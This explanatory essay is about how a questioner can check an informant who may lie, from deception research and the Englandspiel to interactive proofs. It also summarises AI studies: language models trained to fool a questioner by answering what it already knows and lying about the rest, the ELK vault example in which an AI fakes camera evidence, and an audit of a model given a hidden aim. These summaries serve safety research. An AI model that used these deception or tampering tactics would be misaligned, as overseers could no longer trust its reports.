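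In *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not. They told half of the participants beforehand that someone would check whether their statements could be verified. Truth-tellers who were warned added checkable details, but liars did not, so the warning made liars easier to detect. The warning seems to help because honest people learn from it what evidence to offer.

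The original study probably overestimated the effect, however. In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 72 people in the Netherlands and warned them all. The liars stole an exam from a university mailbox, while the truth-tellers went about their normal business on campus. Everyone then wrote a statement claiming to have done only normal things. Truth-tellers again gave more checkable details, but the effect size was 0.49, compared with 1.14 among the people Nahari and colleagues had warned. Counting all details, checkable or not, worked better, with an effect size of 0.80. Verschuere and colleagues also noted that at least one of the method's three inventors was an author of each of the 13 published reports in an earlier review.

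Two meta-analyses found a moderate effect. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) puts it at 0.49, enough to classify about 60% of people correctly on the same assumptions as before. In that analysis, the effect was larger for alibis but smaller when people had an incentive to seem credible, which real liars nearly always have. Palena, Caso and colleagues, in *The Verifiability Approach*, put the effect at 0.42 and found that it depended partly on whether people had been warned.

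### Why the questioner must sometimes check

If the questioner counted checkable details without checking any, a liar could pass by inventing a few witnesses. Ioannidis and colleagues analysed this problem as a game between a suspect and a judge. The suspect can make a precise or a vague statement. A false precise statement takes effort to invent, and the judge can spend resources to have it checked. The suspect gets an extra penalty if she convicts him after a check shows that he lied.

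Unless lying is prohibitively hard, the judge gains from the suspect's statement only if a guilty suspect would sometimes refrain from lying when he knew she checked every precise statement. When this condition holds, there is an equilibrium in which innocent suspects are always precise and guilty ones are sometimes precise and sometimes vague. The judge checks some of the precise statements and convicts anyone who is vague.

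In a simplified version, half of all suspects are guilty and a check always exposes a lie. The judge loses 1 if she acquits a guilty suspect and 0.1 each time she checks. She is willing to check some precise statements and not others only if exactly one in ten is false. Guilty suspects must therefore lie one time in nine, so that innocent suspects make nine precise statements for each false one.

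Suppose a guilty suspect gains 1 from an acquittal, loses 0.2 by inventing a lie, and loses a further 1 if caught. He is equally willing to lie or be vague if the judge checks 40% of precise statements. If he loses 0.4 by inventing a lie, she needs to check only 30%. Guilty suspects still lie one time in nine, because that rate depends on the judge's payoffs and not on theirs. If she lost 0.05 by checking instead of 0.1, they would lie only one time in nineteen.

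Ioannidis and colleagues also found in their fuller model that, once lying is risky enough for the equilibrium to exist, cheaper or more reliable checks give the judge more useful information, but making lying harder or punishing it more severely does not. A patient who wants more honest answers may therefore gain more from an easy way to get a second opinion than from harsher penalties for doctors who lie.

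A check based only on the wording of a statement lacks this protection, because a liar can reword his account to pass it without adding a new fact that might turn out to be false. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) found that detection by both people and software fell to chance when false accounts were tailored to the check in use, but not when they were tailored to a different one.

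### Consistent answers from machines

People have also used contradictions to test computer systems that outperform their judges. Fluri and colleagues proposed this in 2023 in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A person who can't judge a chess engine's assessment of a position can still give it two equivalent positions and check whether its assessments agree. Fluri and colleagues found that an engine sometimes gave opposite assessments, and that GPT-4, then a leading language model, predicted that sports records would get better and then worse over the years, although a record can only improve.

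A later paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions between forecasts by how much money someone could make by betting against them. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a person who bets against both at those odds is sure to profit. The paper found that forecasters with fewer such contradictions tended to be more accurate. But these forecasters were not trying to deceive anyone, so the result doesn't show that a deceptive forecaster with few contradictions is likely to be accurate.

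A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, though it doesn't show which one, or whether the informant was lying or mistaken. A lack of contradictions proves much less, because an informant can imagine a world that differs from the real one in a single respect and answer every question as if that world were real. A sufficiently capable informant could do this without contradicting itself, however many questions the questioner asked. More capable informants also make fewer honest mistakes, so a questioner who finds no contradictions can't tell from that alone whether the informant is honest and accurate or lying skillfully.

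The questioner can expose such a liar only by comparing its answers with something outside them. For example, she may ask a question whose answer she already knows.

### Questions with known answers

In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the informant is ready for such questions. One language model, the defender, held private information, such as which team an employee called Diana worked in. Another, the attacker, questioned the defender to try to get it. In about two-thirds of the test cases, the attacker already knew something, such as Diana's division. Both models knew how the company was organised, so the defender couldn't invent a team.

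The attacker kept a trust score. Evasions and contradictions lowered it, and if it reached zero, the attacker ended the conversation. The defender could raise it by correctly answering questions whose answers the attacker already knew. The defender succeeded if the attacker learned nothing true that it didn't already know, but finished wrongly convinced that it had the information.

| Defender | Success when the attacker knew something | Success in all cases |
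|---|---|---|
| Refuses sensitive questions | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Gives false answers without considering what the attacker knows | 4% | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B, told to work out what the attacker believes | 13% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, with the same instructions | 27% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with the same instructions | 34% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 42% | 51% |

The second row shows how much prior knowledge helps a questioner. Simple lies worked in more than a third of all cases, but in only 4% of those where the attacker knew something a lie might contradict. The most successful defenders told the attacker what it already knew and lied about the rest. When the attacker had prior knowledge, the trained version of the much smaller Qwen model beat both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest models of the time.

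The trained model had practised both fooling the attacker and working out what the attacker knew. Another version, trained only on the second task, still succeeded in 41% of the harder cases, up from 13% before training. Trained defenders learned to ask questions that revealed the attacker's knowledge, and to infer it from the attacker's own questions. For example, a questioner who asks "Which team in Operations is Diana in?" reveals that she already knows Diana works in Operations.

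The experiment shows how a defender can exploit a questioner who becomes more trusting after correct answers. It doesn't show that questioners in general do this, because Xiao and colleagues told the attacker in its instructions that correct answers could raise its trust. A question whose answer the questioner already knows is a real test only if the defender can't tell it from the others.

Xiao and colleagues also tried tougher attackers. One asked the same things again from different angles, which reduced the trained model's success in the harder cases from 42% to 31% but made no real difference to Gemini 3 Pro. Another bluffed by pretending to know things it didn't. Gemini 3 Pro then identified the attacker's prior knowledge correctly in only 25% of conversations, down from 49%, and its success in the harder cases fell from 34% to 21%. But a Qwen model trained only to fool the attacker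 succeeded 46% of the time against the bluffer, compared with 34% against the ordinary attacker.

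## Changing the evidence the questioner will see

The lies discussed so far had to fit evidence that the liar couldn't change. A doctor with access to his patient's file can be less careful, because he can put another patient's scan in it. This is tampering, or changing the instruments, records or events that a questioner would use to check an answer. An informant can also change what the questioner remembers or what she counts as good enough evidence.

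### What the questioner ends up believing

A mechanic tells a driver that her brake pipe is cracked when it is sound, then cracks it while she is in the waiting room and shows it to her. Her belief that the pipe is cracked is now true, and any other mechanic would confirm it, but she wrongly thinks he found the crack and would be furious to learn that he made it. A doctor can do the same thing more slowly. He predicts that a patient's back will get worse without surgery, then orders weeks of bed rest that weaken it, which adds a correct prediction to his track record. Volkswagen made its claim that its cars were clean true for the length of each test, because the cars did run cleanly on the test rollers.

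If the doctor swaps the scan instead, the patient's belief that her spine has narrowed will usually be false, but a colleague who reads the file honestly will still confirm it. If her own scan also shows a narrowing, her belief is true only by luck, because the scan in the file is not evidence about her spine.

Suppose the patient said in March that she was stiff in the mornings, and the doctor now tells her, "In March you could hardly walk." If she accepts his version, she has a false belief about the past and may base her decision about the operation on it. He may also change her standards. At first they agreed that surgery made sense only if her leg went numb, but over several visits he persuades her that pain after a long walk is enough. She is then right that she meets the standard, but she would have rejected that standard in March. People also change their standards for good reasons,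 so a change alone doesn't prove manipulation. It matters whether she would still accept the new standard if she knew how and why he had persuaded her.

### The Englandspiel

During the Second World War, German intelligence controlled almost everything that Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) heard from the occupied Netherlands. The Germans called the operation the Englandspiel, or England game. Britain had set up SOE in 1940 to support resistance in occupied countries. SOE dropped Dutch agents by parachute, and they reported to London by radio in code.

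London couldn't see who was sending a message, so each operator had a security check, a deliberate mistake agreed before he left. Huub Lauwers had to misspell the 16th letter of each message, or a letter at a multiple of 16. If the Germans caught him, he could transmit for them and warn London by leaving the mistake out. The Germans could read his code without knowing he had sent a warning, provided he kept the check secret.

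TracesOfWar's *England game* describes what happened next. The Germans arrested Lauwers in The Hague on 6 March 1942. Hermann Giskes, who ran counter-espionage there for German military intelligence, had him transmit German messages. Lauwers gave his captors a false security check, which was to write "stip" or "step" instead of "stop", and on 19 March he sent a message without the real one. MI6, the British intelligence service that then handled SOE's radio traffic, noticed the omission and told SOE. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed it on nerves, forgetfulness, poor equipment or the weather. At the end of March, a German reception party captured another agent who had parachuted in.

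Blizard's excuses had some basis, because the agents' transmitters were weak, many messages arrived garbled, and a single wrong letter was easy to miss. Suppose the check was missing from one in ten messages from free operators and nine in ten from captured ones. A missing check would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/9 in favour of the operator being free. An officer who started at 99 to 1 that Lauwers was free would drop to 11 to 1, or about 92%, and could reasonably carry on.

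After three missing checks in a row, however, the odds would be about 1 to 7, or 12%. SOE considered each missing check separately, so nobody combined the evidence. This calculation assumes that the omissions were independent, which they might not be if a careless operator left out his check every time. But Lauwers had sent his correctly in all 17 of his messages before the arrest.

MI6, by contrast, acted on the same warning, so the check worked. It broke off contact when its captured operator Willem van der Reyden left out his check, and did so again in October 1942 when the Germans tried to use another of its agents' radios.

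SOE even helped the Germans to pass the security check. When another captured operator, Han Jordaan, withheld his check, London told him not to forget it. He then had little choice but to give it to Giskes. *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998) quotes a message in the released British files that told one operator, "You ought to use your security checks." *SOE in France* (Bross, 1967), a review of the official history, says SOE made the same mistake with a captured operator in France. Once the Germans had an operator's check, its presence no longer showed that he was free.

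Giskes also supplied events for London's other sources to report. In August 1942, when London wanted an attack on a German radio station at Kootwijk, his men fired blanks there for a few minutes. Lauwers reported a brave but failed attack, Dutch newspapers carried the story, and London decorated Lauwers's partner, Thijs Taconis, who was in a German prison. A year later the Germans blew up an old barge full of scrapped aircraft parts in Rotterdam and reported it as sabotage. Time's *Books*, a review of Giskes's memoir, adds that he had disguised German agents escort some shot-down British airmen home through Spain. The airmen really did get home, which supported the false story London was being told.

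By May 1943 an SOE memo listed 62 cells and about 420 men in a Dutch sabotage organisation that did not exist, and described them as "well equipped with stores" and "ready for action". According to Lashmar and Staerck, SOE had sent 56 agents to the Netherlands by October 1943, the Germans had met 43 of them on arrival, and only eight of the 56 survived. Other counts differ slightly.

Two agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from their prison in August 1943. Giskes couldn't stop their evidence from reaching London, so he changed how London would judge it by immediately radioing that the Gestapo had turned them into German spies. When they arrived in England the following February with a true account of the whole affair, SOE arrested them.

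Some of the story rests on the word of people who had reasons to embellish it. Lauwers said that he also worked the word "caught" into his messages, but the British burned the telegrams after the war, so his claim can't be checked against them. The Germans' memoirs are no more reliable. The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a research note, compares them with papers a German intelligence officer gave the British. It reports that Giskes remembered a thin moon and a few stars when the first agent landed, while his partner Joseph Schreieder remembered moonlight bright enough to drive by.

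### A gauge that checks itself

SOE judged the messages mainly by their content. It believed its operators' reports that the network was growing, and it trusted the operators partly because those reports were so encouraging. Philosophers call this reasoning epistemically circular, because it relies on a source to show that the same source is reliable.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives the example of Roxanne, a driver who trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it works. When the gauge reads full, she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right this time. After doing this for months, she has a long list of correct readings and infers that the gauge is reliable.

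Roxanne has never looked in the tank. Her list would be just as long and free of errors if the gauge were stuck, so each entry has a likelihood ratio of 1. Vogel called this bootstrapping, and nearly everyone agrees that her reasoning is flawed, but it is harder to say where. If the gauge is reliable, many philosophers would accept that she learns from it that the tank is full. She clearly knows what it reads, and her other steps are simple logic and ordinary generalisation.

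Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Stewart Cohen argues that the same problem arises for any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before a person has any justification for thinking the source reliable. In another of his examples, someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and infers that it can't be a white table under a red light. That seems far too easy, since a white table under a red light would look the same. But if people must first have reason to trust their eyes, it is hard to see how they could get that reason without using their eyes. Some philosophers reply that people have some justification for trusting perception before they use it.

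Roxanne's problem is easier to solve because she can check the gauge with a dipstick. She should do this after a long drive, because a gauge stuck on full would match the dipstick if she had just filled the tank. A source's own reports can also show that it is unreliable. If the gauge still reads full after 800 kilometres, she can conclude that it is broken, because she knows that cars use petrol.

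Checking with an outside source may not help if the informant controls what reaches that source. In late 1942 Anton van der Waals, a Dutchman working for the Germans, approached a group of Dutch politicians and claimed to be an agent from London. They asked him to prove it by arranging an announcement on Radio Oranje, the Dutch government's broadcast from London. TracesOfWar reports that the Germans used one of their captured radios to arrange the announcement. The broadcast was genuine and the people who made it were honest, but Van der Waals used his new contacts to cause more than 150 arrests.

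### Descartes's demon

In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes imagined an informant with unlimited control over the evidence. A powerful and cunning demon produces everything he seems to see, hear and touch, and may deceive him about his own body and memories. He has no independent check, because the demon would also produce the experience of making one. If the demon gives him exactly the experiences he would have in an ordinary world, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely in either case.

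Descartes found one belief that the demon couldn't make false, which was that he existed while he was thinking. To get further, he argued that God exists and would not let him be deceived about what he perceives clearly and distinctly. His contemporary Antoine Arnauld asked how he could be sure of that argument without already trusting his clear and distinct perceptions. Descartes made Roxanne's mistake on a larger scale, because he relied on the same perceptions he was trying to prove reliable.

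Externalists, including Goldman in his general theory of knowledge, think Descartes asked for too much. On their view, whether a person knows something can depend on facts she can't check, such as whether her eyes are reliable. If there is no demon, she knows she has hands, even though she can't prove there is no demon.

This may well be right about knowledge, but it doesn't help the questioner check an answer. An SOE officer could truly have said that his operators' reports gave him knowledge of the Netherlands if the operators were free, but he would still have needed to find out whether they were. Reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, also has trouble explaining what Roxanne did wrong if her gauge happens to work. And it implies that a demon's victim has unjustified beliefs, even though she has the same experiences as other people and reasons from them just as carefully.

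G. E. Moore gave a blunter reply in a 1939 lecture. He held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here was another, and concluded that an external world exists. A follower of Moore can argue that he is surer of having hands than of any premise in a sceptic's argument, so he should reject one of the premises. That is a reasonable way to choose between two arguments, but a deceived Moore would have held up two apparent hands just as confidently, so the gesture can't show whether he is deceived.

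Some philosophers think that seeing a hand can justify believing in the hand, but that this justification doesn't extend to Moore's further conclusion that no demon is at work. In *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, McBride (2017) defends dogmatism, the related view that experience can justify a belief directly, and argues that dogmatists can solve Cohen's problem.

The patient doesn't need to settle any of this. The mere possibility of a demon doesn't change her odds, so it gives her no reason to stop trusting her eyes. Her doctor differs from the demon because she has some idea of how often doctors deceive their patients, and because he controls only a few of the things she could look at.

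### What control costs

An informant who controls the evidence has to keep controlling it for as long as the questioner might look, whereas a lie may only have to pass once. If a deception has a 5% chance of leaking in any month, it has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 months, which is about how long Giskes's lasted, according to *Time*. He needed guards, radio operators, actors for the reception parties and the cooperation of a rival German service, and two prisoners still eventually escaped through a bathroom window.

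Controlling the evidence also creates new demands. The more impressive the imaginary network became, the more London wanted to talk to its leaders in person. Giskes couldn't send George Jambroes, who was in prison, so he reported that Jambroes was indispensable and then that he had died in a gunfight. The next leader supposedly died on his way through France. Mattheus de Bruijne, the Dutch colonel who supplied the agents, noticed that none had come back, and from the end of May 1943 he refused to supply any more.

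In August 1943 the Germans arranged for a Dutch sergeant named Knoppers to travel to England with reports that Giskes and Schreieder had written. Knoppers believed he was working for the resistance. Blizard's successor, Seymour Bingham, took his arrival as a sign that all was well. Knoppers was honest and out of German reach by then, but he knew only what the Germans had let him see, so his arrival was not the strong evidence that an agent's return would have been.

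The Royal Air Force had better evidence, which Giskes hadn't arranged and couldn't easily correct. It lost 12 aircraft on the Dutch flights, more than a tenth of those it sent, when a loss rate of 1% to 3% was normal. If the true rate had been 3% and the flights independent, the chance of losing so many would have been below one in 2,000. The losses were a good reason to investigate, and the air force stopped the flights. They didn't prove that the agents were prisoners, since the Netherlands might have had better air defences.

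Leo Marks, who ran SOE's codes, later said that he had tested the operators themselves. Agents working in fear and bad light made coding mistakes, but the Dutch ones never did. So he sent one of them a message too garbled for an ordinary agent to decode, but not for a professional codebreaker. The reply showed that someone had read it. The Germans had prepared to pass as competent agents, but they gave themselves away by decoding better than a real agent could. Marks reported his suspicions in January 1943, and SOE did nothing about them for months. Its own post-mortem, which Lashmar and Staerck quote, found a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions".

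A questioner can also record evidence before the informant can change it. The driver could photograph her brake pipe before she hands over the keys. Before seeing the doctor, the patient could write down her symptoms and what would persuade her to have surgery. She could also have the hospital send her a copy of the scan directly. Unlike SOE's security checks, these records don't have to stay secret, because the doctor can't change the patient's copy even if he knows about it.

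A matching copy shows that nobody has changed the scan since the hospital sent it. It doesn't show that the hospital scanned the right person, or that the doctor is reading the scan honestly. Her notes will show that her standards have changed, but not whether they should have. Still, the doctor now has to deceive her about a scan he can't replace, and she can show it to someone he has never met.

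### The vault and the diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the AI safety researchers Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied a version of the problem in which the questioner can't count on any evidence being safe from the informant's tampering. In their example, a vault holds a diamond, and an AI system operates the vault's locks, traps and other machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. People can watch the room only through a camera.

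The main part of the system is a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve of. Most of these actions protect the diamond, but a sequence that lets a thief take it and leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera would score just as well. The Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) points out that this could happen without the thief outwitting the system, because people rewarded the system for videos that looked good.

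To predict that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must somehow have calculated that something will interfere with the camera. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it still answers truthfully in harder ones.

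The training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would believe, and gives that as the answer.

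| What happens | What people can see | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief clumsily covers the lens with a photo | A hand, then a photo of the diamond | No | No |
| The system fakes the picture undetectably | The diamond | No | Yes |

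The first three cases can go into the training set because people know the right answers. Both reporters answer these cases identically, so training on them doesn't favour the honest one. People would mislabel the fourth case, so it has to be left out. If they mislabel even a few of the training cases, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter because it copies their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues considered improving the answers by having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the result truthfully. This would catch a reporter that only imitates the people watching. But a reporter that imitated a more careful person, who thought of every trick a human operator might use, would still pass. It would fail later, when the system used a trick that depended on physics no human knew.

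Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to add more cameras, including cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to rely on this because it may stop working as systems become more capable, and whether it works at any given stage is a matter of luck. They also think it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest announcement from their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, asks for methods that would work even if the system had replaced the camera and controls with a simulation that no later action could expose.

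That is close to Descartes's demon, except that the demon's victim has only his experiences, while the people who built the vault can also look inside the predictor. Real systems may never have so much control, and according to the announcement, such situations may not arise in practice. Someone who expects AI systems to face difficulties like Giskes's will see more value in extra cameras than Christiano and colleagues do.

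The contest drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ones with an objection to each. One proposal would penalise a reporter that changes its answers abruptly. For example, a series of thieves might each raise a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The first takes a second to raise it, the next half a second, and so on, until the tenth is too fast for the camera to catch. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event. A direct translator would answer "No, the diamond has gone" both times, but a human simulator would switch from "No" to "Yes".

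It is hard to decide when two events are almost the same. The proposal would compare the predictor's internal states, on the assumption that similar states stand for similar events. But a predictor might describe the world in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the sentence but reverses its meaning. An honest translation would then change abruptly between similar states, and a human simulator might look smoother. Other proposals met similar objections. The organisation awarded 32 prizes, but a proposal only had to overcome the objections the organisation had already listed, so winning a prize didn't mean that it had solved the problem.

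The worst-case problem was still open in 2025, when researchers were mostly testing easier versions on real models. That year Anthropic, an AI company, trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. People could readily understand the hidden aim once they found it, so the experiment didn't test a system whose tricks depend on knowledge people lack.

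## Checks that work even when the informant knows them

An informant who says that 8051 is 83 × 97 gains nothing by knowing that the questioner will multiply the two numbers. Apart from 1 and 8051, no other pair of whole numbers gives that product, so no false answer passes. For some questions, then, no informant, however clever, can prepare a false answer that will pass, although the case against foreseen checks assumed that it always can.

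### Hard to find and easy to check

Finding the factors of 8051 takes more work than checking them. An informant who tried the prime numbers in order would fail 22 times before reaching 83, though he could get the answer at once by noticing that 8051 is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The questioner can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97, without knowing which method the informant used or whether he is honest about anything else.

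NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length (polynomial time). Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems take far longer to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it.

In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied the same idea to ordinary questions. He imagined a genie that answers only by pointing to evidence that would convince any competent person who examined it, whether or not they trusted the genie. If someone asked what happened to Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which vanished in 2014, the genie would say where to find the wreckage. The genie has to answer whenever it can, so if it gave no answer, that would show that no such evidence existed. A real informant's silence wouldn't show this, because the informant may know the answer and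 withhold it.

One of his readers, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, objected that people are poor verifiers. A plan for dealing with climate change may convince people and still fail, and a hostile genie could look for such a plan. The objection is a good one when people judge an answer by how persuasive it is. It doesn't apply to factoring 8051, because multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are correct.

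### A factoring test for beings in visions

Some people who take the hallucinogenic drug DMT report meeting intelligent beings. *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality* (Rodriguez, 2006) proposes a way to test whether the beings exist outside the user's mind. The user memorises a large number, asks the beings for one of its prime factors, and reports the answer afterwards. In a stricter version, one person gives the beings the number, and a second person, who has never seen it, asks them for a factor.

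Whether a single right answer is enough, as Rodriguez thought, depends on the number. One of his examples, 23467, is 31 × 757. The user could have factored it without any beings by trying the primes in order, because 31 is only the eleventh prime.

*DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate* discusses testing whether the beings people report meeting on DMT are real by asking them to factor a large number. Gwern wants a number for which a right answer would rule out other explanations. In 2009 researchers factored a 232-digit number with about 2,000 years of processor time, so he suggests using at least 800 digits, which a person might learn to memorise with about 30 hours of practice. The number shouldn't be one of the RSA numbers, a published list of factoring challenges, because the beings are so improbable that a right answer would more likely mean someone had stolen the factors or hacked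 a computer. The experimenter can't just multiply two large primes either, because sceptics would suspect him of passing on the factors. He needs a number from a public recipe, such as a stretch of the digits of pi, so that everyone can see he didn't choose the factors.

Even then, a right answer would show only that something had factored the number. That would be strong evidence of ability but not of honesty, so the beings' other claims would be as doubtful as before.

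The experimenter would spot a wrong answer at once, but a wrong answer wouldn't show that the beings were imaginary. The user may have been too intoxicated to ask properly or to remember the reply. The beings might have lied or, as Rodriguez notes, might not understand human numbers. Silence is just as hard to interpret. Gwern calculates that after ten unanswered requests, someone who began with no idea how often the beings reply should still allow for any reply rate up to about 28%. If real beings replied to one request in ten, ten failures in a row would happen about 35% of the time.

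### Twenty rounds with two balls

When the informant gives a number's factors, the questioner has something short to check. He may have nothing short to give her for other claims, but she can still test him by making him respond to random choices.

Suppose the questioner is red-green colour-blind, and an informant tells her that two balls are different colours, though they look identical to her. She shows him one ball and puts both behind her back. She tosses a coin to decide whether to switch them, then shows him a ball again and asks whether it is the same one. He is right every time if he can see a difference, but if the balls are identical he can only guess, however intelligent he is.

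A guesser passes one round half the time, two rounds a quarter of the time, and 20 rounds once in 1,048,576 attempts. An honest informant who never slips always passes, so 20 passes are about a million times as likely from him as from a guesser. A questioner who started at odds of 1,000 to 1 against the informant being honest would end at about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

The questioner can also allow for honest mistakes. An honest informant who slips in 1% of rounds would get at least one of 20 answers wrong about 18% of the time. If she accepts 18 or more right answers, he passes 99.9% of the time, while a guesser passes about once in 5,000 attempts.

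The informant can know the whole procedure, including the number of rounds and how the questioner will interpret the result, but not how the coin will land. A doctor who expects his patient's question can prepare one false answer to it. Here the right answer changes at random, so the informant can't prepare his answer in advance.

The test establishes only that he can tell the balls apart, perhaps by a scratch, so she shouldn't conclude that the colours differ. The same problem arises if the patient tries this test on her doctor. Suppose he says that her scan shows a narrowing that a healthy spine doesn't have. Her sister could show him the patient's scan and a healthy person's in random order, without names, and ask which is which. But two people's scans always differ somewhere, so he could pass by recognising some harmless feature, even if the patient's scan showed no narrowing.

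*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes a mathematical version that Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised in the 1980s. The wizard Merlin tells King Arthur that two networks, each with about 10,000 points joined by lines, have different patterns, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. Merlin couldn't prove this by listing every relabelling, because the list wouldn't fit in the observable universe. Instead, Arthur secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its labels, and asks Merlin which network it came from. If the patterns differ, Merlin has enough computing power to tell every time. If they are the same, the scrambled copy could equally well have come from either network, so Merlin can only guess, however much computing power he has.

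Computer scientists call a procedure like this an interactive proof. It must be complete, meaning an honest informant can convince the questioner of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning a false claim passes with at most a small stated probability, whatever the informant does.

### How much an interactive proof can establish

According to the university course notes *Lecture Notes 22*, some results in 1987 suggested that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than written ones. Three advances within a month at the end of 1989 then showed that they are much more powerful. The last was Adi Shamir's, on 26 December.

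Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that two sets of problems are the same. IP contains the problems whose answers a questioner can check in polynomial time by exchanging messages with one informant and making random choices. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse its memory, these include problems that might take longer than the age of the universe to solve. One example is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size. The informant could convince the questioner of the answer, even if the questioner could not work it out alone.

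The theorem also implies that no single informant can prove anything outside PSPACE to the questioner. A computer with that much memory could go through every possible conversation, one at a time, and work out the best chance any informant would have of convincing her. She can check more with several informants who can't communicate.

The method behind the theorem turns a claim into a sum too long for the questioner to add up, then makes the informant defend it one variable at a time. In a small example, the informant has to add up x + y + xy over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, but he says it is 6.

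The questioner asks for the formula in x left after adding up the two cases of y. The true formula is 3x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, which would contradict the informant's total. So he has to send a false one, such as 4x + 1. She then picks a random value for x, say 7, and asks him to defend the number his formula gives at 7. That forces him to send a false formula in y as well, and she picks a random value for y.

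| What the informant has to supply | His answer | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Total over the four cases | 6 | 5 |
| Formula in x | 4x + 1 | 3x + 1 |
| Its value at x = 7 | 29 | 22 |
| Formula in y, with x fixed at 7 | 15y + 7 | 8y + 7 |
| Its value at y = 5 | 82 | 47 |

The questioner can work out the last number in the right-hand column herself by putting 7 and 5 into the original formula. She gets 47, not 82, so she knows that the informant lied somewhere.

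He could have escaped only if she had picked 0, where each of his false formulas agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if she picks at random from a billion numbers, his chance of escaping in any round is at most one in a billion. With 100 variables, she would need to add up about 10³⁰ cases to check the total directly. This method takes 100 rounds, and a liar's chance of escaping is at most one in ten million.

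Shamir's theorem allows the informant unlimited computing power, but an honest informant may need a great deal of it to answer the challenges. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed interactive proofs for informants with more ordinary computing power. A server runs a long calculation for a client and proves that the result is right. The client's checking time grows only slightly faster than the length of the input.

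### What the guarantee depends on

This kind of check requires a precise claim, such as "This network differs from that one." "You need this operation" is too imprecise, because whether it's true depends on how much pain the patient would accept and on what would happen if she waited. She could define those things with a formula, but then she would have to trust whoever wrote it.

The informant must also be unable to predict the challenges. Aaronson notes that if Merlin could see into Arthur's study, he could answer every challenge correctly even if the two networks had the same pattern. So the proof is only as strong as Arthur's belief that Merlin can't see in, which Arthur can't prove mathematically. But Arthur doesn't always need secrecy. In 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that a questioner can replace a test that uses hidden coin tosses with one that uses public tosses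 and only two more rounds. In the example with the sum, the questioner can let the informant see the 7 as soon as she picks it, provided that he has already sent 4x + 1.

Finally, the informant must be unable to tamper with the questioner's own calculation. If he could alter her calculator, he could make it show 82. This condition may not hold when a questioner checks a machine's answers with software the same machine wrote.

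### Guarantees that assume a limited informant

The ball test is sound against any informant, because no amount of intelligence helps someone tell identical balls apart. Many practical checks offer a weaker guarantee. False answers that would pass exist, but the informant would take impossibly long to find one.

Suppose an informant wants to prove next year that he made a prediction today, without revealing it now. He publishes its "fingerprint", a short string of digits that a standard program calculates from the text. Next year he reveals the text, and anyone can run the program on it and compare the fingerprints. There are far more possible texts than fingerprints, so many different predictions share the same one. The check therefore works only if the informant can't find two such predictions. If he found one that a share price would rise and another that it would fall, he could publish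 their common fingerprint and later reveal whichever came true.

Computer scientists call proofs of this weaker kind "arguments". Aaronson explains that they rely on a limit to the informant's computing power and on an unproved conjecture that constructing a false argument would take more power than that. Such conjectures are unavoidable for many purposes. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), most goals in cryptography require functions that are hard to compute.

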